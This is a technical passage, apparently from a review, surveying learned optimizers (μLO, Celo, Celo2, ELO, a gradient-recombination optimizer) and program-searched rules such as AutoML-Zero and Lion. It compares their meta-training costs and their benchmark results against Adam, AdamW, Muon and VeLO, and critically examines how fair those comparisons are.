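μP says nothing about depth or run length, but μLO improved on both. With the width kept at 1,024, the team increased the number of layers from 3 to 16, about five times as many as in meta-training. The standard version of the simple rule diverged at once on the deep fully connected network, and the standard VeLO architecture diverged on the vision transformer and the language model. Both μ-versions trained stably on all three.

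The team also trained three-layer networks for 25,000 steps, 25 times as long as the longest run in meta-training. μLO and μVeLO kept reducing the loss on all three kinds of network. The best standard learned optimizer made no progress on the vision transformer, became unstable on the language model and diverged after 8,000 steps on the image classifier.

This may be because μP keeps the signals inside the network from growing too quickly. In deep networks, the first layer's outputs grew rapidly at the start of training under the standard rule, but with μLO they behaved much as they did in a three-layer network. In the long training run, the final outputs of the network trained with the standard rule almost jumped at step 13,000. Thérien and colleagues say they can't tell whether this stability causes the better transfer or is just another sign of it.

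These tests show that μLO and μVeLO remain stable on deeper networks and over longer runs, where the standard versions often fail. The team included tuned Adam only for reference, so the tests don't show that a learned optimizer is the best choice there.

The widest fully connected networks had 8,192 units per layer. The greatest transformer width was 3,072 according to the paper's list of limitations, but 4,096 according to one of its figures. A three-layer transformer of width 3,072 has about 340 million weights in its layers (roughly $12n^2$ per layer), plus about 100 million for each table linking its 32,000 tokens to vectors. The tests therefore stop at about the size where VeLO began to fall behind and its most serious problems started.

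A 2024 workshop version of *μLO* describes the new optimizers as often matching or exceeding the released VeLO on wide networks. The 2025 version's results are more mixed. μLO and μVeLO beat VeLO on fully connected networks of width 8,192, but VeLO did better on the language model of width 3,072. VeLO had an advantage there because its meta-training included language models and much longer runs, while μLO's included only image classifiers.

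### Celo: an update rule and a schedule

Celo keeps its update rule and its learning-rate schedule separate, as people do when they pair Adam with a schedule. The update rule is much like the 197-parameter rule. The scheduler is an LSTM with 64 units that outputs one number, $o_t$, for the whole model at each step. Celo multiplies every weight's update by

$$\eta_t = \alpha e^{o_t}$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant. The exponential lets the scheduler change the step size by large factors.

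The scheduler receives only information about the training loss and how much of the run is complete. Unlike VeLO's LSTM, it receives no statistics about each tensor's gradients. Moudgil and colleagues reasoned that gradient statistics differ greatly between tasks, while the loss and progress signals look similar for small and large models.

They meta-trained the update rule first, then froze it and meta-trained the scheduler. On unfamiliar tasks, the schedules typically start with a warm-up, then repeatedly raise and lower the step size. They also adjust to the planned length of the run.

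Both stages use task augmentation, the weight rescaling from VeLO's meta-training. Each task has a random factor $\tau$ between 0.001 and 1,000, and the model multiplies its weights by $\tau$ before using them. For example, Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001 would behave as if the rate were 0.0000001 when $\tau = 0.001$ and 0.1 when $\tau = 1{,}000$. Four small datasets can therefore provide a wide range of training problems. VeLO's task generator often used separate factors for different parts of a network, but a single factor for the whole network worked best for Celo.

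The four meta-training tasks are the 8 × 8 image classifiers that Huang and colleagues later used, with about 2,400 weights each. Meta-training took 100,000 outer steps, with inner runs of up to 2,000 steps, and finished within 24 hours on one RTX8000 GPU. Moudgil and colleagues tried five outer learning rates with three random seeds each, so a full sweep could take up to 360 GPU-hours, still less than 1/8,000 of VeLO's chip time.

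### Scores that a few bad runs can't dominate

Celo's test set has 17 tasks from VeLOdrome, with three runs per task. Learned optimizers sometimes fail badly, and one diverged run can ruin an average. Moudgil and colleagues therefore borrowed measures from reinforcement learning, where researchers face the same problem when they compare results across many games. Each run gets the score

$$s = \frac{\text{final loss of the best Adam run}}{\text{final loss of the optimizer under test}}$$

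so a score above 1 beats Adam. The interquartile mean, or IQM, drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. The optimality gap caps every score at 1, averages the capped scores and subtracts the result from 1. It measures how far the optimizer falls short of Adam on the runs where it loses.

Suppose four runs score 0.2, 0.9, 1.1 and 3.0. The plain average is 1.3, which makes the optimizer look much better than Adam. The IQM is 1.0, and the optimality gap is 0.225, mostly because of the first run. The IQM alone would not show that failure, so the two numbers are best reported together.

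The team also calculates a speedup for each run by dividing the number of steps in the best Adam run by the number the optimizer needs to match that Adam run's final loss. If the optimizer never matches it, the speedup is zero.

When a score is one loss divided by another, the same score doesn't mean the same thing on every task. An optimizer that lowers a language model's loss from 5.0 to 4.8 scores 1.04, while one that lowers an autoencoder's loss from 0.02 to 0.01 scores 2.

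### Which ingredient helped most

Moudgil and colleagues removed or replaced one part of Celo at a time:

| Version | IQM of final loss | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|
| Full Celo | 1.20 | 0.01 |
| Scheduler also receives tensor statistics | 1.19 | 0.02 |
| Augmentation for the update rule only | 1.16 | 0.04 |
| Augmentation for the scheduler only | 1.10 | 0.08 |
| No augmentation | 1.07 | 0.04 |
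| Adam in place of the learned update rule | 1.06 | 0.05 |
| No scheduler | 0.99 | 0.12 |
| Update rule and scheduler trained together | 0.89 | 0.16 |

Training the update rule and the scheduler separately mattered most. When the team trained them together, the optimizer quickly overfitted to the four meta-training tasks and did worse than Adam on new ones. The scheduler was the next most important factor. Without it, the learned update rule only matched tuned Adam, so much of Celo's lead comes from changing the step size during the run. The learned rule also contributes, since the schedule worked much better with it than with Adam's rule.

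Leaving out the tensor statistics barely changed the results. Celo needs fewer resources to run without them, but these numbers don't support the idea that such statistics prevent transfer.

Augmentation also helped every other learned optimizer the team tested. It raised the IQM of the simple per-weight rule in *Practical tradeoffs* from 0.89 to 1.05, moving it from behind Adam to ahead of it. The IQM of a small version of VeLO, meta-trained on the same four tasks, rose from 0.90 to about 1.00.

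### What Celo beat, and what it didn't

Celo had the best interquartile mean for both final loss and speedup among the optimizers in the main comparison, including 15 hand-designed ones. The scores for the hand-designed optimizers come from tuned runs that the VeLO team had released, including the long NAdamW search. Beating NAdamW is the more impressive result because Celo ran without tuning, while NAdamW had both tuning and a schedule.

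Celo's speedup over Adam was 1.86 when measured in steps, but each of its steps takes much longer. On an older V100 GPU, a step for a vision transformer took 39.5 milliseconds with Celo and 6.7 with Adam. Celo's steps took about 2.2 times as long as Adam's for the two recurrent language models and 13 times as long for one tiny transformer. The slowdown per step was larger than 1.86 on every task with timings for both optimizers, except one that trains another learned optimizer. At these sizes, Adam would usually reach the same loss in less time.

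By the team's count, Celo performs 288 operations per weight, which should add about 38% to a training step with a batch of 128. The measured delay is far greater, so most of it doesn't come from arithmetic, and better software might remove much of it.

The paper's claim that Celo outperforms VeLO refers to versions of VeLO that the team meta-trained on Celo's budget. The released VeLO was still ahead:

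| Optimizer | Meta-training | IQM of final loss | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO, small version | 24 GPU-hours | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| VeLO, full-size architecture | 24 GPU-hours | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| Celo | 24 GPU-hours | 1.20 | 0.01 |
| VeLO as released | 4,000 TPU-months | 1.41 | 0.00 |

Unlike Celo, VeLO was meta-trained on tasks of these kinds, so the last two rows don't compare transfer on equal terms. Still, Celo's better design closes about half of the gap between VeLO on a small budget and VeLO on the full one. The retrained VeLOs in this table had no task augmentation. With it, the small-budget version scores about 1.00, and Celo still closes roughly half of the remaining gap.

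All of these runs lasted 2,000 steps. In a separate experiment with runs of 10,000 steps, a version of Celo meta-trained on runs of up to 5,000 steps had an IQM of 1.85, against 0.34 for the small VeLO with the same meta-training. That is twice the length of the longest meta-training runs for both optimizers, compared with 25 times for μLO.

Celo's test models were also much smaller than μLO's. The largest, a vision transformer and the two recurrent language models, have roughly 10 to 13 million weights, about 5,000 times as many as the networks used in meta-training. The original Celo was unstable on larger MLCommons workloads. Moudgil and colleagues redesigned it as Celo2 in 2026.

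Celo's training recipe could be combined with μLO's width scaling, since Celo changes how the optimizer learns and μLO rescales its output. Moudgil and colleagues suggested this in 2025. In July 2026, Huang and colleagues still listed μP and the newer CompleteP, which also covers depth, as promising additions to the optimizers they had trained with little compute.

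## 2026: learned optimizers meta-trained in hours and tested on billion-parameter models

Moudgil and colleagues presented Celo2 at ICLR 2026. They attributed the original Celo's failure on large models to its learned schedule, so they meta-trained only an update rule and let the user set the learning rate. Meta-training took 4.5 hours on one GPU, and the rule trained a 1.3-billion-parameter language model without diverging. Two more designs that took little compute to meta-train followed in July and October.

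### One step of Celo2

Celo2 starts from the 197-parameter rule in *Practical tradeoffs*. At every training step it handles each weight matrix as follows:

1. It caps every entry of the gradient at ±1,000 and updates its running averages. Three of these average the gradient, with decay constants of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. One averages the squared gradient with a constant of 0.95, and others average the squared gradient over rows and columns.
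2. It assembles 28 inputs for each weight, which are the older rule's 39 without the eleven that encode the step count, and rescales them as that rule does.
3. A network with two layers of eight units turns the 28 inputs into one number per weight. The older rule also had a magnitude output, which Celo2 drops.
4. Five Newton–Schulz iterations, taken from Muon, orthogonalize the resulting matrix.
5. Celo2 divides the matrix by its root mean square (RMS), so that a typical entry has size one.
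6. It multiplies the result by the user's learning rate and subtracts it from the weights, along with a small weight-decay term.

If $F$ stands for the inputs, $\eta_t$ for the learning rate and $\lambda$ for the weight decay, then

$$u = f(F;\theta), \qquad O = \mathrm{NS}_5(u), \qquad \phi_{t+1} = \phi_t - \eta_t\,\frac{O}{\mathrm{RMS}(O)} - \eta_t\lambda\,\phi_t$$

In the language models, AdamW updates the token embeddings and the one-dimensional parameters such as biases.

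Step 5 fixes the size of every update. With a learning rate of 0.0002, a typical weight moves by 0.0002, whatever numbers the small network produces. A bad output can still move the weights in a bad direction, but it can't make the update too large.

Celo2 also omits the step count from its inputs. This helps because a rule meta-trained with step-count inputs on runs of up to 2,000 steps was not trained on the values those inputs take at step 40,000. Both changes make transfer easier by reducing what the outer loop has to learn.

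The learned part is a small network with 28 inputs, two layers of eight units and one output, which gives it 313 meta-parameters. Moudgil released the meta-parameters for Celo2-base, a version without orthogonalization or AdamW, as a 1.83-kilobyte file named *celo2-base* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

### Eighty million inner steps

The four meta-training tasks are the same kind of 8 × 8 image classifiers that Celo used, with the same random rescaling of the weights. The outer loop uses persistent evolution strategies with segments of 50 steps and minimizes the average training loss. It takes 100,000 outer steps with 8 tasks in parallel. With one plus-and-minus pair per task, that makes

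$$100{,}000 \times 8 \times 2 \times 50 = 80 \text{ million inner steps,}$$

or about 5,000 per second over the 4.5 hours. The example search from *Practical tradeoffs* needed 128 million.

Huang and colleagues later ran the same recipe on an H100, a faster GPU than the L40S that Moudgil's team had used, and it took 5 hours 11 minutes. The meta-training time is therefore easy to reproduce, but it covers only the final search. The published ablations include about a dozen separately meta-trained versions, which would add more than 50 GPU-hours.

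### Language models, ImageNet and Atari

| Test | Weights | Steps | Multiple of the longest meta-training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 30M | 4,600 | 2.3 |
| GPT-2 | 124M | 4,700 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 XL | 1.3B | 12,400 | 6.2 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 86M | 50,000 | 25 |

GPT-3 XL is about 540,000 times as large as the networks used in meta-training, a ratio that Moudgil and colleagues round up to a million. Each language model's step count follows from its batch size and token budget. GPT-3 XL got 10 tokens per weight because compute was limited, while the two smaller models got 20, the ratio recommended in DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study. The experiment doesn't cover the much longer runs that developers often give models of this size.

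Celo2 stayed stable on all three language models, but its performance relative to AdamW is less clear. The paper's main figure presents Celo2 as outperforming a well-tuned AdamW, while the text calls it competitive.

AdamW may also have been at a disadvantage on GPT-3. The team took AdamW's learning rates from earlier studies, which had searched more widely, and only tuned the weight decay somewhat. The learning rate drops from 0.0048 on GPT-2 to 0.0002 on GPT-3, a factor of 24, although the network is only 2.7 times as wide. Scaling the rate inversely with width, as in μP, would lower it to about 0.0018. The best rate also depends on depth and run length, but 0.0002 could easily be too low.

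The AdamW baseline used a decay constant of 0.999 for its average of squared gradients. The team had found 0.95 clearly better on language for Celo2-base, and its example code uses 0.95 for the AdamW component inside Celo2. AdamW may therefore have done better with a lower constant, so the evidence that Celo2 beats it at 1.3 billion weights is weaker than the evidence that Celo2 is stable at that size.

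On ImageNet, Celo2 beat tuned AdamW and VeLO over 50,000 steps. Moudgil and colleagues say this run exceeds earlier tests of transfer to longer training. It was twice as long as the longest run in *μLO*, but each was 25 times as long as the longest run used to meta-train its optimizer.

The Atari tests used PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm with which VeLO had done poorly on the Ant walking task. Celo2 matched AdamW on Asterix, Freeway and Space Invaders over five random seeds, while VeLO got stuck at much lower scores. Reinforcement learning produces a different kind of gradient, because the data depend on what the network has learned so far. But the networks were small, with two hidden layers of 64 units. AdamW's best learning rate in all three games was 0.001, the highest tried, so a higher one might have done better.

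### The comparison with VeLO

Moudgil and colleagues tuned Celo2 more than VeLO. For the language models, they searched over seven learning rates and three strengths of weight decay for Celo2, up to 21 combinations, and reported the best result. They also gave Celo2 a hand-designed schedule, with a warm-up over the first 5% of the run followed by a cosine decay to zero. VeLO ran in its default mode, given only the planned run length and the current training loss. Yet they describe VeLO, along with AdamW, as a well-tuned baseline "under the same tuning budget".

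The tuning matters because Celo2's best learning rate varied 23-fold across tasks. It was 0.000464 for the smallest language model and for Space Invaders, 0.000046 for the vision transformer and 0.00002 for GPT-3. Running Celo2 at one fixed rate on every task, as users in effect do with VeLO, would have given worse results on at least some of them.

The hand-made schedule probably matters too, since the original Celo owed much of its lead over Adam to its schedule.

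VeLO's default mode also lacks weight decay, the penalty on large weights that Metz and colleagues had to add for language models. Celo2 and AdamW both used a weight decay of 0.1 in the language experiments. A fairer test would give VeLO as many runs as Celo2 and vary its weight decay and planned run length across them.

Even that would probably not rescue VeLO at 1.3 billion weights, well past the size at which it starts to fall behind.

 

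The ImageNet result is more informative because VeLO had most of the advantages there. Its meta-training had included vision transformers, downsized ImageNet images and runs of up to 200,000 steps, yet Celo2 reached VeLO's final validation loss in about half the steps. However, this compares the best of seven runs with a single run. All the optimizers also began to overfit once accuracy on new images neared 66%, so final validation loss is an imperfect measure of how quickly each one learned.

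Celo2 looks like the better choice on large models for someone who can run a sweep, but it doesn't replace VeLO as an optimizer that needs no learning rate.

### How much of Celo2 is learned

Moudgil and colleagues tested their design choices on Celo2-base, in which the small network updates every weight. They changed one thing at a time and trained the 30-million-weight language model on 600 million tokens:

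| Version of Celo2-base | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Default | 3.812 |
| 16 units per layer | 3.857 |
| Squared-gradient decay of 0.999 | 3.893 |
| Magnitude output restored | 3.900 |
| No RMS normalization | 3.961 |
| RMS normalization added only after meta-training | 3.992 |
| 4 units per layer | 4.128 |
| No task augmentation | 4.417 |

Task augmentation made the largest difference, as it had for several earlier learned optimizers. RMS normalization helped only when it was used during meta-training, so the outer loop does produce a different update rule when it cannot control the step size. The smaller differences are harder to interpret because each version has only one score, and two searches with the same settings can produce optimizers of different quality.

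These results also qualify the claim that a rule meta-trained on tiny images transfers to language. Meta-training used no text, but the team compared layer sizes, decay constants and output formulas by the loss each gave when training a language model, so some of the adaptation to text came from the team's own design choices.

Celo2-base was stable on GPT-2 and took the same time per step as Adam. Adding Newton–Schulz iteration improved it, and giving the one-dimensional parameters to AdamW improved it further. Both additions worked better when meta-training also included them. In small models, the full Celo2 leaves a large share of the weights to AdamW, which also updates the token-embedding table. With 50,257 tokens at width 384, that table holds about 19 million weights, nearly two-thirds of the 30-million-weight model. In GPT-3 XL, the table's share is only about 8%.

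The comparison with Muon isolates the learned part best. The team used a version of Muon that rescales each orthogonalized update to an RMS of 0.2, and it built a variant of Celo2 with the same rescaling. The two then differed only in the matrix they orthogonalized, which was a running average of the gradient for Muon and the small network's output for Celo2. On GPT-2, the final validation losses were:

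| Optimizer | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Celo2 with the 0.2 multiplier | 3.35588 |
| Muon | 3.35636 |
| Celo2, default | 3.36785 |

The learned rule lowered the loss by 0.0005, which is far too small a difference to show an improvement without repeated runs. The 0.2 multiplier, which people had chosen, lowered it by 0.012. Celo2 had a lower loss than Muon for most of the run, but it finished effectively tied with a simple running average that needs no meta-training and much less memory.

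Muon is also the most important baseline for large language models. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the developers of GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 adopted it for pretraining. Muon and Celo2 both spend time on Newton–Schulz iteration, so comparisons by step can overstate their advantage. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares Muon with AdamW on two small language models and two vision transformers. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired comparisons at equal data, but AdamW led on language when they were compared by training time. The reference version of Muon spent over half of that time in the optimizer. Celo2's reported slowdown of 1.3 times is smaller, but it would still cancel a small lead in steps.

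### ELO: more compute for late training steps

Most meta-training runs start from random weights and stop early, so they repeatedly cover the beginning of training and rarely reach step 10,000. In July 2026 Huang and colleagues introduced ELO (Efficient Long-Horizon learning), a meta-training method that shifts compute towards the later stages of training, where learned optimizers tend to fail. They applied it to two existing optimizer designs, Celo2 and a simple per-weight rule.

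ELO keeps a buffer of partly trained models. When one stretch of training ends, the next has an 80% chance of resuming from a saved state, with a preference for the difficult regions, and otherwise starts from new random weights. If every run simply had an 80% chance of continuing after each stretch, it would last five stretches on average, or about 5,000 steps. Some runs go much further. In the team's tests, the latest step reached was 5,153 with a resume probability of 10% and 91,221 with one of 90%.

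Each saved state includes the running sum of perturbations that persistent evolution strategies need. Huang and colleagues prove that, with this sum, resuming from a saved state adds no bias under the same assumptions as the original method. In practice some bias probably remains, because a state that has waited in the buffer comes from an older version of the rule.

The buffer alone made things worse, because the rule is still poor early in meta-training and its errors accumulate over a long run until the meta-gradients become large and noisy. ELO therefore starts by training the rule only to imitate a hand-designed optimizer, called the expert, and adds the inner training loss later.

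The usual way to score imitation is the squared difference between the learned optimizer's update and the expert's, which mixes up direction and size. If the expert's update is $e$, an update of $2e$ has the right direction but twice the length, and its squared error is $\|e\|^2$. An update of zero has the same error, although it makes no progress. ELO scores direction and size separately, and weights of 0.7 on direction and 0.3 on size worked best. Adam was the best expert for the simple rule, and Muon was the best for Celo2, which already contains Muon's matrix step.

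On one H100, meta-training with ELO took 4 hours 23 minutes for the simple rule and 6 hours 25 minutes for Celo2, which is 36% and 24% longer than without ELO. The table gives ImageNet accuracy after 50,000 steps, averaged over three seeds. The curriculum baseline gradually lengthens the meta-training runs to 10,000 steps and also imitates Adam.

| Optimizer | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
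| AdamW | 75.81% | 74.03% |
| Simple learned rule | 65.31% | 32.10% |
| Simple learned rule, curriculum | 71.91% | 67.65% |
| Simple learned rule, ELO | 74.08% | 75.15% |
| Celo2 | 75.76% | 75.86% |
| Celo2, ELO | 76.11% | 76.42% |

The simple rule gains 43 percentage points on the vision transformer, which is good evidence that short meta-training runs had limited its performance. Celo2 had much less room to improve, and ELO adds about half a point to its result. Each optimizer had its own sweep of learning rates, weight decay and image augmentation, so these comparisons are fairer than the one between Celo2 and VeLO. However, the image baselines don't include Muon.

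The table also retests Celo2, which keeps its lead over AdamW on a vision transformer but has none on ResNet-50. This appears to be the only published retest, and it isn't independent, since Eugene Belilovsky is an author of both papers.

On language, Celo2 with ELO beat AdamW and Muon at 30 and 124 million weights, but Muon did better at 1.3 billion weights and about 10 billion tokens. The win at 124 million is weaker evidence because Huang and colleagues had chosen the 80% resume probability by its validation loss on that same model and token budget, using mainly the simple rule. Their small image test favored 10%, so without the language-modeling results they might have chosen a much lower value.

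### Recombining stored gradients

Celo2 and ELO still evaluate a small network for every weight. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (KAIST, South Korea, October 2026) describes an optimizer that makes one set of decisions for up to 256 weights at a time.

For each group of weights, the optimizer stores averages of past gradients over separate stretches of time. The first slot holds the latest gradient, the second an average of up to two older ones, the third up to four, and so on. Six slots cover 63 steps and seventeen cover 131,071. A small transformer with 37,389 meta-parameters looks at summary statistics of the slots and assigns each slot $S_h$ a share $a_h$. The shares are never negative and add up to one. The network also sets an overall scale $s$, and the weights move by

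$$\Delta\phi = -s\sum_h a_h S_h, \qquad 0 < s < 2$$

Meta-training used four networks with fewer than 10,000 weights each and took 0.87 hours on a B200 GPU. The runs were only 160 steps long, so meta-training could backpropagate through 20-step segments instead of using evolution strategies. The meta-loss rewarded a falling loss on held-out data. The outer loop took 64 steps. The inner loop took 2,560 steps in total (four 160-step runs on each of four tasks), or about twice that if the overlapping segments repeat each step, compared with 80 million in Celo2's search.

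The group then applied the optimizer without tuning to much longer runs and unfamiliar kinds of model:

| Task | Learned | Adam | SGD with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Tiny, 100,000 steps (validation loss) | 3.463 | 3.810 | 6.222 |
| GPT-Tiny, 50,000 steps (validation loss) | 4.250 | 4.268 | 4.686 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 (test accuracy) | 31.1% | 27.6% | 32.5% |
| Nine graph-network tasks (mean test accuracy) | 76.5% | 73.8% | 73.0% |

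In the two language models, the learned rule updated only some of the weights, while Adam trained the embeddings and the output layer. Judging by Adam's memory use, BERT-Tiny has about 4.4 million weights, with only about 0.4 million in its two transformer layers. When the learned rule updated all the weights, it still converged but did worse than Adam on both language models, with losses of 3.889 and 4.299. The learned rule also lost its advantage on BERT-Tiny when the group cut the stored history to 63 steps, even with Adam training the embeddings.

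The group did not tune any of the baselines because it wanted to compare how optimizers perform without tuning. Adam ran at a learning rate of 0.001 on every task, and both versions of SGD ran at 0.01. This is a reasonable comparison, but a win over an untuned Adam is much weaker evidence than the results for Celo2 and ELO.

The SGD baseline's low learning rate is a particular problem. The learned update is a weighted average of raw gradients multiplied by a scale that starts at one, so its closest hand-designed counterpart is SGD with momentum at a learning rate near 1. The baseline's momentum of 0.9 can make its steps up to ten times larger, but that is still equivalent to a rate of only about 0.1. Running the baseline at a rate near 1 would show how much the learned shares contribute.

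An untrained copy of the network would be another useful control. The outer loop used Adam with a learning rate of 0.001, so in 64 steps it could move each meta-parameter by only about 0.06. Small changes to thousands of meta-parameters can add up, but the stored averages and the starting scale, both designed by hand, may account for much of the performance.

The optimizer also increases memory use more than arithmetic. When applied to all weights, it adds 3.5% to the arithmetic of a BERT-Tiny training step and 16.6% to that of a GPT-Tiny step, and the steps take 1.14 and 2.34 times as long, respectively. With seventeen slots of history per weight, it needs 301 megabytes for BERT-Tiny, compared with 35 for Adam. At four bytes per number, a model with 1.3 billion weights would need about 88 gigabytes for this history, compared with about 10 for Adam's two averages.

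## 2017 to 2026: optimizers found by searching over programs

Celo2's learned part is a set of 313 numbers. Other groups have searched over formulas and short programs instead, as the genetic programming work of 1994 did, so their results are rules that a person can read and edit. The best known of these rules is Lion, which a Google team found in 2023 with about 3,000 TPU-days of search, one-fortieth of VeLO's chip time.

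These searches differ greatly in how much human knowledge their building blocks contain. A search that can use Adam as a single building block has much less to discover than one that starts from addition and multiplication.

### Formulas assembled from familiar parts

*Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Bello, Zoph and colleagues, 2017) trained a recurrent network to write update formulas. To build a formula, the network picks two quantities, applies a function to each and combines the results, repeating this up to four times. The available quantities include the gradient, its running average, the signs of both, and the complete updates of Adam and RMSProp. Each formula trained a small convolutional network for five passes over CIFAR-10, and the resulting accuracy was the recurrent network's reward. A typical search covered between a million and 100 billion possible formulas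 and took less than a day on 100 CPUs. One result, PowerSign, multiplies the gradient by $e \approx 2.7$ when it has the same sign as its running average, and divides it by $e$ when it doesn't. PowerSign did slightly better than Adam in Google's translation system and slightly better than RMSProp on ImageNet, but worse than Adam on a small language model.

### AutoML-Zero: starting from high-school mathematics

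*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) gave its search much less to start with. The search had to find the model, the gradient and the update rule together, using 65 operations that students typically learn before calculus, with no derivatives or neural network layers among them.

Each candidate is a program with three functions that share a small memory of numbers, vectors and matrices:

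- Setup runs once and fills the memory with starting values.
- Predict reads one example and writes its prediction to a fixed place in memory.
- Learn runs after each prediction during training. It also sees the correct answer, and it can change anything in memory.

To score a program, the system runs Setup, alternates Predict and Learn over the training examples, and then runs Predict alone on new examples. The system does not designate any of the memory as weights in advance, so a program learns only if its Learn function writes something that Predict later uses.

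The main search began with empty programs and repeated the following cycle on every processor core:

1. Remove the oldest of the 100 programs in the population.
2. Choose ten programs at random and copy the best one.
3. With 90% probability, mutate the copy by inserting or deleting an instruction, rewriting a whole function at random, or changing one argument of an instruction.
4. Score the copy and add it to the population.

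Good programs are rare in this space. In a side experiment on linear regression, only one random program in ten million beat a hand-written solution, even though the team had restricted the search to the necessary operations and the right program length. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on that problem, and its advantage grew on harder problems.

The main search ran on 10,000 CPU cores for five days, about 137 core-years. Real and colleagues don't report how many programs it tried, but they give a speed of 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second on each core, which would make 9 to 43 trillion over the whole run. The true number is probably lower because some tasks were too large for that speed. The speed also counts duplicates, which got their scores from a cache, and weak programs that the system stopped early.

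The search could try so many programs because the tasks were tiny. Each task was to distinguish two classes of images using at most 8,000 training examples. Half of the processes worked on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as cats and trucks, and the other half on pairs of MNIST digits. A random projection reduced each image to between 8 and 256 numbers, compared with 3,072 in a full CIFAR-10 image.

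### What AutoML-Zero rediscovered

The claim that evolution rediscovered backpropagation comes from a separate and much easier search. A random two-layer network with eight inputs generated the data. The team allowed only the operations that such a network needs and fixed the length of each function. With only one task, the evolved program contained the right weights, but with 100 tasks, each with different weights, the program had to learn them.

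The program predicts $\hat y = v \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx)$, where $M$ and $v$ hold the weights of the two layers. Write $\eta$ for the learning rate, $\delta = y - \hat y$ for the error, and $a$ for a vector with a 1 for each active hidden unit and a 0 for the others. The evolved Learn function then amounts to

$$M \leftarrow M + \eta\,\delta\,(a \odot v)\,x^\top, \qquad v \leftarrow v + \eta\,\delta\,a$$

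where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The first update is exact gradient descent. The second is an approximation, since the true gradient has the activations $\mathrm{ReLU}(Mx)$ in place of $a$.

The best program from the main search, which had a longer list of operations, is less familiar. It adds noise to the input, multiplies pairs of input features together, scales the gradient to length one, and predicts with the sum of all its weight matrices from training. On full-size images from two CIFAR-10 classes, it reached 84.1% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for a tuned two-layer network and 77.7% for logistic regression.

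Real and colleagues had to retune all the program's constants for the full-size images. In some other programs, the learning rate was the length of a vector, which happened to be a good value on the small tasks but a bad one on larger inputs. Lv and colleagues had seen the same kind of failure in the 2016 LSTM, which had memorized a step size. With a program, though, Real and colleagues could find the faulty line, replace it with a constant and tune that.

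The training conditions also affected which methods evolved. In one experiment, the team started from the two-layer network and allowed only ten passes over 800 examples. Learning-rate decay appeared in all 30 searches, compared with only 3 of 30 when the team allowed 100 passes.

Even this search space contained a good deal of human knowledge. People had supplied the division into three functions, the order in which they run and the useful matrix operations. Programs also received one example at a time and had no loops, so the search could not find methods that work on whole batches.

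### Lion starts from AdamW

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, wanted an optimizer for real models, so they made the problem easier. Their programs receive the weights, the gradient and the current learning rate, and return an update. Each program can store two extra numbers per weight, as Adam does. It can use 45 mathematical functions, including one that computes a running average in a single step:

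$$\mathrm{interp}(x, y, a) = (1-a)\,x + a\,y$$

The search starts with a population of 1,000 copies of AdamW and uses an evolutionary loop much like AutoML-Zero's. Starting from AdamW mattered a great deal, because the best of two million random programs tried on a small task was still significantly worse than AdamW. Tuning AdamW's constants with four times the compute also did worse than the full search, so the changes to the formula were useful.

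A trial took up to 20 minutes on one TPU v2 chip. Each search used 100 chips for about 72 hours, enough for 21,600 trials of 20 minutes. It generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs, but about 89% duplicated earlier ones and didn't have to be run. The team ran five searches, then another round starting from the best program so far, using about 3,000 TPU-days in total.

Like other published costs, this figure seems to cover only the successful attempt. Chen and colleagues also present statistics from 50 searches, which would have taken about 15,000 TPU-days if all were full size. Testing the candidates on larger tasks would have added more.

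### Selection on larger tasks

The searches suffered from meta-overfitting, in which candidates kept improving on the small tasks but got worse on a task about 500 times as large. This began early in half of the 50 searches, and the searches where it began later tended to produce better optimizers.

Chen and colleagues passed promising programs through a series of larger tasks, which they call funnel selection. A program that did well on the small task had to beat the baseline on one about ten times as large, and then on one 100 times as large. Most programs failed before reaching the tests that needed the most compute. The team's target models still took more than 10,000 times as much compute to train as the small tasks.

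### Simplification by hand

The program that came through selection still contained several unnecessary steps. It capped the gradient, took its arcsine, and computed a hyperbolic cosine that it never used. The team removed all of these without any loss of quality. Its essential lines were

$$m = 0.101\,g + 0.899\,v, \qquad v_{\text{new}} = -0.109\,g + 1.109\,m, \qquad \text{update} = \frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2}}$$

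The last line still resembles AdamW, which divides $m$ by $\sqrt{v}$. This line instead divides $m$ by its absolute value, so only the sign of $m$ remains.

The first two lines can also be combined. With the evolved constants, they give $v_{\text{new}} \approx 0.003\,g + 0.997\,v$, an average over roughly 330 steps. Chen and colleagues describe the constants as about 0.9 and 1.1, which gives $0.01\,g + 0.99\,v$, an average over roughly 100 steps. Lion uses 0.99 by default, so this setting comes partly from the search and partly from human rounding.

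### One step of Lion and one of Adam

Lion keeps a single running average $m$ and updates each weight by

$$\phi_{t+1} = \phi_t - \alpha\big[\mathrm{sign}(0.9\,m_{t-1} + 0.1\,g_t) + \lambda\phi_t\big], \qquad m_t = 0.99\,m_{t-1} + 0.01\,g_t$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight decay. The update gives the newest gradient ten times as much weight as the stored average does.

The table shows one step for two weights, leaving out weight decay and Adam's correction for early steps. Both weights start with an average gradient of 0.02. The first weight's gradients have been steady, while the second's have fluctuated, with a typical size of 0.2. Lion's learning rate is a tenth of Adam's, as Chen and colleagues recommend.

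| | Steady weight | Noisy weight |
|---|---|---|
| New gradient $g$ | 0.02 | −0.1 |
| $0.9m + 0.1g$, used by both optimizers | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| Adam: divided by typical gradient size | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Adam: change in weight, $\alpha = 0.001$ | −0.001 | −0.00004 |
| Lion: sign | 1 | 1 |
| Lion: change in weight, $\alpha = 0.0001$ | −0.0001 | −0.0001 |
| Lion: stored average afterwards | 0.02 | 0.0188 |

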